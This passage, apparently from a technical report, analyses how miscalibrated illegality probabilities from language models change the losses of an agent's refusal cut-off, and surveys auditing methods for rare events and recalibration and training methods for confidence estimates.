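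Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the general formula. If the stated and the true probability fall on the same side of the cut-off, the error costs nothing, however large it is. If they fall on different sides, the extra expected loss is

(*C* + *L*) × |true probability − *t*|.

In the example this is 100 × 0.04 = 4. The stated probability doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that stated 0.9% for the same request would have done as much damage as one that stated 0.0001%.

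*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that decisions are especially sensitive to miscalibration when the risk is close to the threshold, since a small error is enough to change them. But by the formula, each changed decision does little harm, because acting and declining are almost equally good there. The serious mistakes happen when a request's true probability is far from the threshold and the model's estimate falls on the other side.

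At low cut-offs, those mistakes are usually failures to refuse. With a 1% cut-off and the costs above, a needless refusal causes a loss of at most 1, even if the act is certainly lawful. With *b* = 2, acting when the model should refuse causes a loss of up to 8.1, for a request just below the effective threshold of 9.1%. Needless refusals can still cause the larger total loss, because they may affect far more requests.

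### Where the requests lie

A calibration error changes decisions only for requests whose true probability lies between the intended cut-off and the effective threshold. The total harm therefore depends on how many requests fall in that gap. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests:

- 9,000 have a true probability of illegality of 0.05%;
- 800 have 0.5%;
- 150 have 3%;
- 50 have 30%.

On average, 28 of the acts are illegal. The table shows the expected loss from all 10,000 requests, measured in needless refusals. The ratio *L*/*C* is 9, 99 or 999, which gives cut-offs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

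| Estimates or policy | ECE | Loss at 10% | Loss at 1% | Loss at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 152 | 1,022 | 5,472 |
| Overconfident (*b* = 2) | 0.002 | 152 | 1,322 | 13,022 |
| Underconfident (*b* = 0.5) | 0.026 | 257 | 9,972 | 9,972 |
| Too low throughout (*a* = −1) | 0.002 | 152 | 1,022 | 5,472 |
| Perform every act | – | 252 | 2,772 | 27,972 |
| Decline every act | – | 9,972 | 9,972 | 9,972 |

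The model with *a* = −1 gets every probability wrong but causes no extra loss, because none of these requests falls in its gaps. At the 1% cut-off, for example, the gap runs from 1% to 2.7%, and the nearest requests are at 0.5% and 3%. The same model would cause extra loss on a mix that included requests inside the gaps.

The overconfident model does no harm at the 10% cut-off. At the 1% cut-off, it lets through the 150 requests with a 3% probability of illegality, and at 0.1% it also lets through the 800 with a 0.5% probability. Its total loss at the 0.1% cut-off is higher than the loss from declining everything, so the business would do better without the model. The underconfident model declines all 10,000 requests at both the 1% and 0.1% cut-offs.

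In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) simulated medical risk models with 500,000 patients per setting. They distorted accurate risks by changing the intercept or the slope, then compared each model with treating everyone, which here corresponds to declining every act, and with treating no one, which corresponds to performing every act. Models that understated small risks were sometimes worse than treating everyone when the cut-off was below the overall rate of the disease, and models that overstated risk were sometimes worse than treating no one when the cut-off was above that rate.

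In the example above, 0.28% of acts are illegal. At a cut-off of 0.1%, which is below that rate, the overconfident model becomes worse than declining everything. Grave harms therefore involve both the lowest cut-offs and overconfidence, the error that does the most damage at low cut-offs.

Van Calster and Vickers also found in their simulations that estimates that were too moderate, meaning too close to the overall rate of the disease, never made a model worse than both simple policies. This finding doesn't apply to the underconfident model in the table, which is worse than performing every act at cut-offs of 10% and 1%. A language model that hedges towards 50% when only 0.28% of acts are illegal overstates nearly every risk.

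The same study includes a real case with a *b* of about 1.9. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients predicted whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign. Among 315 American patients, 27% had benign tissue. At cut-offs up to 15%, using the model was worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign.

A second medical example shows how many decisions a shifted threshold can affect. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk, tested on 2 million patients. Doctors traditionally treated people with a ten-year risk of at least 20%. At that threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overstated the risk, would select 206. Their C-statistics were almost the same, at 0.771 for the well-calibrated model and 0.776 for the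 other.

### Why ECE is a poor guide

The overconfident model in the table has an ECE of 0.002, which would look excellent in any published comparison. Yet its estimate for the 150 requests at 3% is about 0.1%, which understates the odds 32-fold. This error adds only 0.0004 to the ECE, because ECE multiplies the gap of 2.9 percentage points by the share of requests affected, 1.5%. The underconfident model's ECE of 0.026 is also lower than the average of 0.037 for reasoning models on LifeEval, but an agent using that model would refuse every request at a 1% cut-off.

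Grouping estimates can completely hide errors at low probabilities. Researchers usually compute ECE by sorting estimates into bins. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, uses 15 bins of equal width. The lowest of these would cover probabilities of illegality from 0 to 6.7%, a range that contains the refusal cut-off for every harm more than 14 times as bad as a needless refusal.

Suppose a model assigns a 0.5% probability of illegality to each of 1,000 acts and 5.5% to each of another 1,000, and 3% of each group is illegal. If both groups fall in the same bin, the measured expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, because the average estimate and the actual rate of illegality are both 3%. With a 1% refusal threshold, the agent performs the first 1,000 acts, which are six times as likely to be illegal as the model estimated.

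Pooling different subjects has a similar effect. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested the decision model Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, using 31 benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.047 across all of them combined, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would get 0.074 there by chance alone. Jev ranked the cases in each benchmark well, but its average probability typically missed the actual rate by 12.5 percentage points, and these errors partly cancelled when the benchmarks were pooled. A legal test that mixes privacy, tax and employment questions could hide the same kind of error.

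Because ECE doesn't show the direction of an error either, Michael and colleagues measured overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

Training a model to lower its ECE does not necessarily produce better decisions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tracked one model, Qwen3-8B, through training that rewarded well-calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but it became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The training had mostly shifted answers among a few frequently used confidence values until the model's average confidence matched its accuracy.

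### Measures built for decisions

These problems have led researchers to measure miscalibration by the losses it causes. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) define Calibration Decision Loss as the most anyone could gain from corrected estimates in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. In their example, a forecaster says 40% when the true chance of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing. They prove that the decision loss is at most twice the ECE and can be as small as the square of the ECE.

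At first sight this is reassuring, since it means that ECE tends to exaggerate the harm. But the losses grow in proportion to the payoffs, and a refusal rule's payoffs are far from the range between 0 and 1. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give a bound for yes-or-no decisions with a single cut-off. Converted into the costs used here, the extra expected loss per request is at most

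(*C* + *L*) × ECE = *C* × ECE / *t*.

With an ECE of 0.037, *C* = 1 and a cut-off of 1%, the calibration error might cause a loss equivalent to up to 3.7 needless refusals per request. Declining everything causes at most 1 per request. An ECE larger than the cut-off therefore gives no useful guarantee, though the actual loss may be small.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, asked which threshold is safest in the worst case if the builder knows only the size of the ECE. As long as the ECE is below the intended cut-off, and the cut-off isn't close to 100%, the intended cut-off remains the safest. Beyond that point the safest threshold falls quickly. For an intended cut-off of 5%, it is still 5% at an ECE of 0.05, but 1.2% at 0.052 and practically zero at 0.053. In general it reaches zero when the ECE equals *C*/*L*, so if an illegal act is 999 times as bad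 as a needless refusal, an ECE of about 0.001 is enough to make near-total refusal the safest policy.

This worst-case rule helped in some of Rothblum and Yona's tests on 2,159 patients with brain injuries. One model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and lowering the threshold effectively removed the harm this caused. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming a large error made the threshold needlessly cautious and lost much of the model's value. For an underconfident language model, the rule would lower a threshold that is already far too low in effect.

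Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which fits threshold rules better than ECE. It is the largest difference, over all ranges of estimates, between the actual and predicted numbers of illegal acts in a range, divided by the total number of acts. In the example with 2,000 acts and a measured ECE of zero, the range below 1% contains 30 illegal acts where the model predicted 5, so the error is 25/2,000, or 0.0125. An auditor can estimate this measure reliably from data, which isn't true of ECE in general.

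The guarantee covers only losses that the builder could avoid by changing the estimates without reversing their order, so it can miss some of the harm when higher estimates don't mean higher risk. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that some compromise is unavoidable if an agent acts on its raw estimates. If every estimate is a slightly different number, such as 1.37% or 1.38%, each occurs only once in a test, and in hindsight there is always a better response to it. Their solution is to round the estimates before applying the cut-off, which makes the full loss measurable. For a sliding threshold, the rounding would have to be very fine near zero.

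A builder who already knows how bad each outcome is can measure the loss from miscalibration more directly. *TypedBench* adds up the losses from a decision model's choices per 10,000 decisions, using a given table of losses. For a refusal rule, an auditor would apply each cut-off to test cases with known answers, add up the losses, and compare the total with that of the best possible cut-off on the same estimates. The auditor has to do this separately for each level of gravity, because the table of 10,000 requests shows that a model can be harmless at 10% and worse than useless at 0.1%.

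Even perfect calibration leaves some avoidable loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss, and it arises when acts with different true probabilities receive the same estimate. Among 100 owners who get the 2% estimate in the deletion example, about two face a lawsuit, and for them the probability that deletion is illegal is 75%. With a 10% cut-off, the agent deletes all 100 mailboxes. At *L* = 9 and *C* = 1, the expected loss from those two deletions is 13 higher than the expected loss from declining them. Adjusting the 2% estimate can't separate these two owners from the other 98, because all 100 would receive the same new estimate.

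## Checking very small probabilities

All of these checks need test cases with known answers, and an auditor needs more cases as the cut-off gets lower. About 30 cases are enough to test a claim about a 10% probability. But the most serious harms need cut-offs of 1% or far less, and the misuse rates in *Claude's Constitution* go as low as 1 in 1 million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model rates *n* acts as very unlikely to be illegal, and an auditor finds that all of them were lawful. The true rate of illegality among acts rated this way could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no illegal act is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, which for small *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

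| Claim about the rate of illegality | Cases needed if none is illegal | Cases needed if one is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Only acts that the model rates below the cut-off count towards these totals. A good model can also fail the test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, a sample of 3,000 cases will include at least one illegal act 78% of the time. The true rate has to be as low as 0.01% for a sample of that size to have about a 74% chance of including none.

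The next table shows what the rule would give for existing legal test sets if every case were an act that the model had rated as safe and that proved lawful.

| Test set | Cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation under the EU's AI Act | 120 | 2.5% |
| Colorado unemployment benefits | 250 | 1.2% |
| Divided US appeals court decisions | 500 | 0.6% |
| EU-Agent-Bench (Lichkovski and colleagues) | 600 | 0.5% |
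| CaseHOLD, the questions Demir used for testing | 5,314 | 0.06% |
| CaseHOLD, the questions reserved for training | 42,509 | 0.007% |

These bounds are optimistic. The CaseHOLD questions are about holdings, not illegality. If all ten versions of each original request in EU-Agent-Bench have the same answer, that set has only 60 independent cases and the bound rises to 5%. Lichkovski and colleagues also say the machine-written versions are lower quality.

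*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) cites a larger compliance dataset called OmniCompliance-100K. If it has 100,000 independent cases, as the name suggests, a clean result on all of them would support a claim of about 1 in 33,000. Prediction markets provide far more outcomes. Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets. No comparable record exists for everyday acts such as deleting e-mails.

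### How models state small probabilities

A model must also be able to express small probabilities, but most of the evidence suggests that models use very few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. If it were equally overconfident when judging acts lawful, 21% of the acts to which it assigned a 0% probability of illegality would be illegal.

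*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values, the highest of which was 98%, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. If a model's confidence that an act is lawful also never exceeded 98%, its estimate of the probability of illegality would never fall below 2%. An agent that declines whenever that probability is above 1% would then decline every request.

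Suppose instead that a model can output only 0%, 1% or 5% for acts it rates as probably lawful. The sliding threshold then has only three settings for those acts.

| Cut-off | Cost of an illegal act relative to a needless refusal | Acts the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | none |
| 3% | about 32 | those rated 5% |
| 1% | 99 | those rated 1% or 5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | those rated 1% or 5% |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | those rated 1% or 5% |

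Once the cut-off is below 1%, lowering it further changes nothing. The agent still performs every act rated 0%, however terrible the possible harm. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often those acts are illegal. If 3,000 of them have all proved lawful, a cautious builder could treat "0%" as 0.1%, and the agent would then decline or refer every request with a cut-off of 0.1% or less.

Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem. Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale. But one step on that scale is 5 percentage points, which is too coarse for a cut-off of 1%.

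Merdjanovska and colleagues produced finer estimates by averaging the possible values of each digit, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95", but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The weighted estimate is 88 + 3.5 = 91.5%. This method raised the number of distinct values from 8–12 to at least 630, but lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.235 to 0.234.

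*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) compares ways of building a confidence score across 25 combinations of model and question set. Asking the model for a single confidence score gave between 1 and 13 usable cut-offs. Asking ten narrower questions and combining the scores with a fitted formula gave up to 282. However, fitting the formula requires cases with known answers, and using it sometimes made the ranking of cases worse. For GPT-4.1 mini on biomedical questions, the ranking score fell from 0.953 to 0.667.

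A less demanding option is to ask for several estimates at once. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes a model that gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher was both a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The model built this precise-looking average from familiar round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that this format reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 setups tested, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But in the first study, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 points on problems with a calculable answer.

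### The lowest forecasts

In Nel's forecasting test, events that four of the models rated less than 10% likely happened far more often than forecast.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 35.6% |

Claude's forecasts implied that about two of the 36 events would happen, but seven did. Some models tend to report confidence in their own answer, but that probably doesn't explain these low probabilities, since a model would rarely choose an answer it thought only 5% likely to be right. GPT-5.2 made only one forecast in this range.

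Yang and colleagues found the opposite for OpenAI's o3, which was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10%. Unlike Nel's, the models in that study had news and market prices. Many of the low forecasts were probably also easy. The 72,136 yes-or-no questions included whether each team would win a championship, and most teams obviously won't. The result also groups together all forecasts from 0 to 10%, so it can't show whether o3 can tell a 0.1% chance from a 5% one.

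More capable models aren't necessarily better at forecasting extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster but may suddenly change course, such as epidemics and house prices. More capable models did worse because they set the upper end of their forecasts too high. When the same forecasts were scored at a single conventional threshold, the more capable models scored better.

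Like ECE, the Brier score is barely sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the true probability of illegality is 0.1% and a model estimates 1%, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00008. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules designed for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. Better scoring rules make such errors visible, but an auditor still needs data on outcomes to apply them.

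That paper is one of a growing number on rare behaviour by language models themselves. Such behaviour matters because models handle so many requests that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) runs each test prompt many times, measures how often it produces the unwanted behaviour, and uses the trend in the highest of these rates to predict the worst cases among a much larger set of prompts.

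An auditor could use this approach to estimate how often a model will give a clearly illegal act a probability below the cut-off. It can't show how often acts rated 0.1% are illegal, because somebody still has to establish each act's legal status, however many times the model is run.

### Breaking the probability into parts

Splitting a small probability into larger ones that an auditor can test is one way around the shortage of cases. Suppose that deleting the valve maker's mailbox is illegal only if it contains complaints the company has to keep (A) and no other copy exists (B). Among comparable companies, A is true of 1% and B of 5%. If A and B are independent, the probability that the deletion is illegal is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%. This is below the valve maker's cut-off of 0.1%, so the agent deletes the mailbox.

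But A and B may have a common cause. Suppose that one company in ten has no working complaints system, which makes both A and B more likely, and that A and B are independent among companies with a working system and among those without one.

| Companies | Share | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working complaints system | 10% | 5.5% | 32% | 1.76% |
| Working complaints system | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
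| All | 100% | 1% | 5% | 0.185% |

The true probability is 0.185%, nearly four times the first answer, so the agent should decline. Separate tests of A and B would not reveal the mistake, because their overall rates are still 1% and 5%. Given only those two rates, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

The safe method is to multiply the probability of A by the probability of B *given A*, here 1% × 18.5%. This doesn't assume independence, but it requires a second sample of companies where A is true. Suppose the auditor finds A in 10 of 1,000 mailboxes, then collects 100 mailboxes with such complaints and finds no other copy in 18 cases. The estimate is 0.18%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.09% to 0.4%. Checking 1,100 ordinary mailboxes directly for illegality would find about two cases, which gives a wider range of about 0.02% to 0.7%.

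Wrongly assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. If companies with serious complaints take more care to keep copies, A makes B less likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports a related problem with a method that removes the correlation between signals inside a model and then treats them as independent, though they may still depend on each other. That method's errors on rare events were mostly overestimates. The paper's own method multiplies conditional probabilities, as in the calculation above.

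Decomposition also requires a complete list of the ways to break the law. If an overlooked privacy rule makes 0.2% of such deletions illegal, it adds more to the probability of illegality than A and B together.

Language models can help with the arithmetic, but their estimates for combined events are sometimes incoherent. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either alone, compared with 58.5% of people's. An agent should therefore estimate each part and calculate the product instead of asking for the combined probability.

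### Pooling, panels and comparisons

Auditors can also pool similar requests. Deletion requests from cafés, law firms and device makers might together supply the 3,000 cases needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000. The claim holds for the pool, and applying it to each kind of business assumes that their rates of illegality are about the same. If only 100 of the cases come from device makers and all are lawful, the upper bound for device makers alone is 3%. Even if 1% of their deletions were illegal, a sample of 100 would contain no illegal deletions 37% of the time.

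A pool of test cases can also miss a rare kind of request entirely. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance of this as about e^(−*mε*), where *m* is the number of cases and *ε* is the share of requests of that kind. If one request in 10,000 concerns evidence in a criminal investigation, a test with 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing none. An agent that handles 100,000 requests will receive about ten such requests.

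For acts that never reach a court, a panel of lawyers can judge whether the act was illegal. This assumes that the panel's mistakes are much rarer than the illegality being measured. If a panel wrongly calls 1% of lawful acts illegal, it will report about 30 violations in 3,000 lawful cases, when the auditor is trying to confirm a rate below 0.1%. A second panel can recheck those 30 quickly. Violations that the first panel missed are harder to find, because the second panel would have to recheck the other 2,970 cases. If the first panel misses half of all violations, the upper bound on the rate of illegality doubles.

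Asking the panel for probabilities instead of verdicts avoids the need for thousands of cases, but someone then has to check the panel's estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes how slow feedback makes this difficult for forecasts of extreme risks. People also usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*).

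A panel of language models would be cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models play five experts and averaged their estimates of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, which is good for ordinary success rates, but even 1.6 points is 16 times a cut-off of 0.1%.

The last option is to compare acts instead of stating numbers. The agent would judge whether deleting the mailbox is more or less likely to be illegal than several reference acts with known rates, and place it between two of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed something similar for human forecasters, using risks such as being struck by lightning. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that comparative judgments can be more stable than absolute ones. This may also be true of language models. *Predicting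 Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that they often misjudge the overall level of risk even when they rank cases well.

This method assumes that a model can rank very unlikely acts as well as ordinary ones, and that the reference acts don't distort its judgment. Evidence on the second assumption is mixed. In earlier studies that Jhang reviews, larger models and reasoning models were less swayed by numbers they had just seen, but some stronger GPT models were still swayed even when told to ignore the numbers.

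The reference rates also have to be measured. Showing that a reference act is illegal less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 resolved cases. But this is needed for only a few reference acts, rather than every kind of request, and an auditor can choose acts with plentiful records, such as routine filings that a regulator checks at random.

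## Correcting the estimates

A developer whose model gives poor probabilities can adjust the numbers afterwards, which is called recalibration, or train the model to give better ones. Recalibration takes less compute and works with any model, but it requires cases with known answers that resemble the agent's real requests.

### Inverting the error

The error model above treats the stated log-odds as *a* + *b* × the true log-odds. Once a builder has estimated *a* and *b*, running the equation backwards gives the correction:

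log-odds(corrected) = (log-odds(stated) − *a*) / *b*.

The usual name for this method is Platt scaling. It has four steps.

1. Collect requests like those the agent will receive, and have lawyers establish whether each act is illegal.
2. Get the model's probability for each request, using the same prompt and settings as in real use.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the legal answer from the log-odds of the stated probability. Its slope β and intercept α give *b* = 1/β and *a* = −α/β.
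4. Apply the correction to new estimates, after testing it on cases that played no part in the fit.

Suppose the fit gives *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1.5, so the model is overconfident and biased towards "lawful". Its stated probability that deleting the e-mails is illegal is 0.5%, or −5.29 in log-odds. Subtracting *a* gives −4.79, and dividing by 1.5 gives −3.20, or 3.9%. With a cut-off of 1%, the agent would delete the e-mails if it used the stated probability but decline if it used the corrected one.

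A stated probability of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the builder has to substitute a small number. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses one in a million. In the example, that would give a corrected probability of 0.014%, while substituting 0.1% would give 1.4%. Since this arbitrary choice can decide the outcome, it is safer to treat "0%" as a separate group and measure how often the acts in it prove illegal.

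Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets *a* to zero and estimates only *b*. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the ECE of four language models used as content moderators by a factor of 3.5 to 6 on cases not used in the fit. The fitted *b* ranged from 5.7 to 8.1. When *b* is 5.9, a stated probability of 0.1% becomes about 24%.

Temperature scaling can't move an estimate across 50%, so it can't remove a one-sided bias. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models on science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. On the science questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the smallest Gemma 3 model from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

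Fitting either correction is difficult when illegal acts are rare. If 0.28% of requests are illegal, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 contains about three illegal acts. A builder will probably add more illegal acts to the sample, but then the correction makes every estimate too high. If half the sample is illegal, as in the earlier example of litigated cases, but only 1% of real requests are, the builder has to subtract ln 99, or 4.6, from each corrected log-odds.

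That subtraction assumes that the model's estimates for illegal acts follow the same distribution in the sample as in real use, and that the same holds for lawful acts. Afrin and Shihab tested an automatic version that estimates the new rate from cases without known answers. It helped in a simulation where only the rate had changed. When they applied corrections from one real subject to another, it made the estimates worse than the uncorrected ones 49% of the time.

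### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with the rising step curve that best fits the cases, so it can correct errors that a line can't describe. Suppose 3% of the acts rated 1% likely to be illegal are illegal, but only 1% of those rated 2% are. A curve matching both rates would have to fall, so the method merges the two groups. If they are the same size, both get 2%.

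Isotonic regression's extra freedom requires more data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared it with Platt scaling on conventional statistical models, fitting each on 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression tended to overfit small samples.

Merging also leaves a sliding threshold with fewer settings. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. If none of the acts in the lowest group was illegal, isotonic regression assigns that group exactly 0%, which is below every cut-off. Platt scaling avoids the zero, but only by extending a line fitted mostly to higher probabilities. With either method, a cautious builder would use the rule of three to set a minimum estimate.

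### What recalibration can't repair

Platt scaling with a positive slope changes the estimates but not their order. Shen proves that any cut-off on the corrected estimates therefore selects the same cases as some cut-off on the original ones. Isotonic regression also never reverses the order, though it can give different estimates the same corrected value.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Platt scaling improved calibration but barely changed how well the models ranked cases. The Brier scores of the four models without special training improved by 0.077 to 0.102, but no model's C-statistic changed by more than 0.003.

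Gemma 3 12B, an extreme case in Shen's study, answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but had a C-statistic of 0.509. Its confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were wrong, so the best correction would give nearly all of them about 89%. A legal model with the same weakness would give the café and the valve maker the same probability after correction. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) likewise found that Platt scaling with 1,000 labelled cases per concept often cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03 but left Brier scores poor. Telling legal acts from illegal ones more reliably requires more facts, a better model or further training.

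### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can reward a model for its probabilities as well as its answers. The reward should come from a proper scoring rule, one under which the model does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score is such a rule. If an act has a probability *p* of being illegal and the model states *c*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

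The last term doesn't depend on *c*, so the loss is smallest when *c* = *p*. Penalizing the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome would instead teach the model to round small risks down to zero. For an act with a 2% probability of being illegal, the average penalty would be 0.039 for stating 2% and only 0.020 for stating 0%.

The logarithmic score is better suited to grave harms than the Brier score because the Brier score is barely sensitive to errors near zero. Both scores are proper. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a model states 0.1% when the true probability is 2%, its expected logarithmic loss is about 42% higher than if it had stated 2%, while its expected Brier loss is only about 2% higher.

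Wang and colleagues explain why such rewards often achieve little. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers it tries. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, so training could rarely reward low confidence. After training with a Brier reward, one model was 39.1% less accurate on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

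To fix this, they first show the model a wide range of confidence figures. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and its own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, a correct answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target. With this preparation, the same Brier reward produced an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.31 on subjects outside the training data. For a refusal rule, the model would need the same variety near zero, with many examples at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.

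Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training extend to unfamiliar legal tasks. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini on trivia, arithmetic and college-level questions from a collection covering 14 fields, including law. They set its target confidence by sampling several answers to each question, checking how much the answers agreed, and measuring how often answers with that level of agreement were right. As a separate task, they trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They then tested its stated confidence on 4,366 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

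| Training | LegalBench ECE | LegalBench C-statistic | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Stating confidence | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Training on stated confidence improved calibration on LegalBench, which was not in the training data, but calibration on TruthfulQA worsened by a statistically insignificant amount. Skill did not reliably transfer between stating confidence and comparing questions. Learning to compare questions did not improve the C-statistic of the stated confidence figures, and learning to state confidence did not make the model better at comparing legal questions. Estimating the probability that an act is illegal is a third task, so a builder should train and test for it directly.

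### Learning from another model's probabilities

A builder without labelled cases can train one model to imitate another's probabilities, a method called distillation. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a law firm to run on its own hardware, to imitate the decision model Jev on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions. Some of the questions had the right holding removed, as in the main experiment.

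| Model | Accuracy | ECE | C-statistic for spotting a missing holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 0.504 | 0.658 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 0.025 | 0.777 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 74.9% | 0.023 | 0.889 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 0.056 | 0.784 |

Training on Jev's probabilities took 90 minutes on one graphics card and removed nearly all of the measured calibration error. The student model also became about as accurate as Jev, but Demir warns that it inherits Jev's mistakes. Training on the correct answers instead produced a more accurate model with about the same ECE, so labels are still worth paying for. Demir trained each version only once and tested it on the same kind of question it was trained on. If Jev underestimated the risk in everyday requests, a student trained on its estimates would probably do so too, and only labelled cases would reveal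 the error.

### How far a correction travels

Afrin and Shihab measured how well a correction works when a builder reuses it on another subject. Language models judged whether answers were correct in eight areas, including arithmetic, computer code and summaries. The table covers 448 transfers with eight small models and compares the corrected probabilities with the originals.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Made the estimates worse |
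|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on another subject | −0.052 | 34% of transfers |
| Temperature scaling fitted on another subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new subject | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new subject | −0.171 | 9% |

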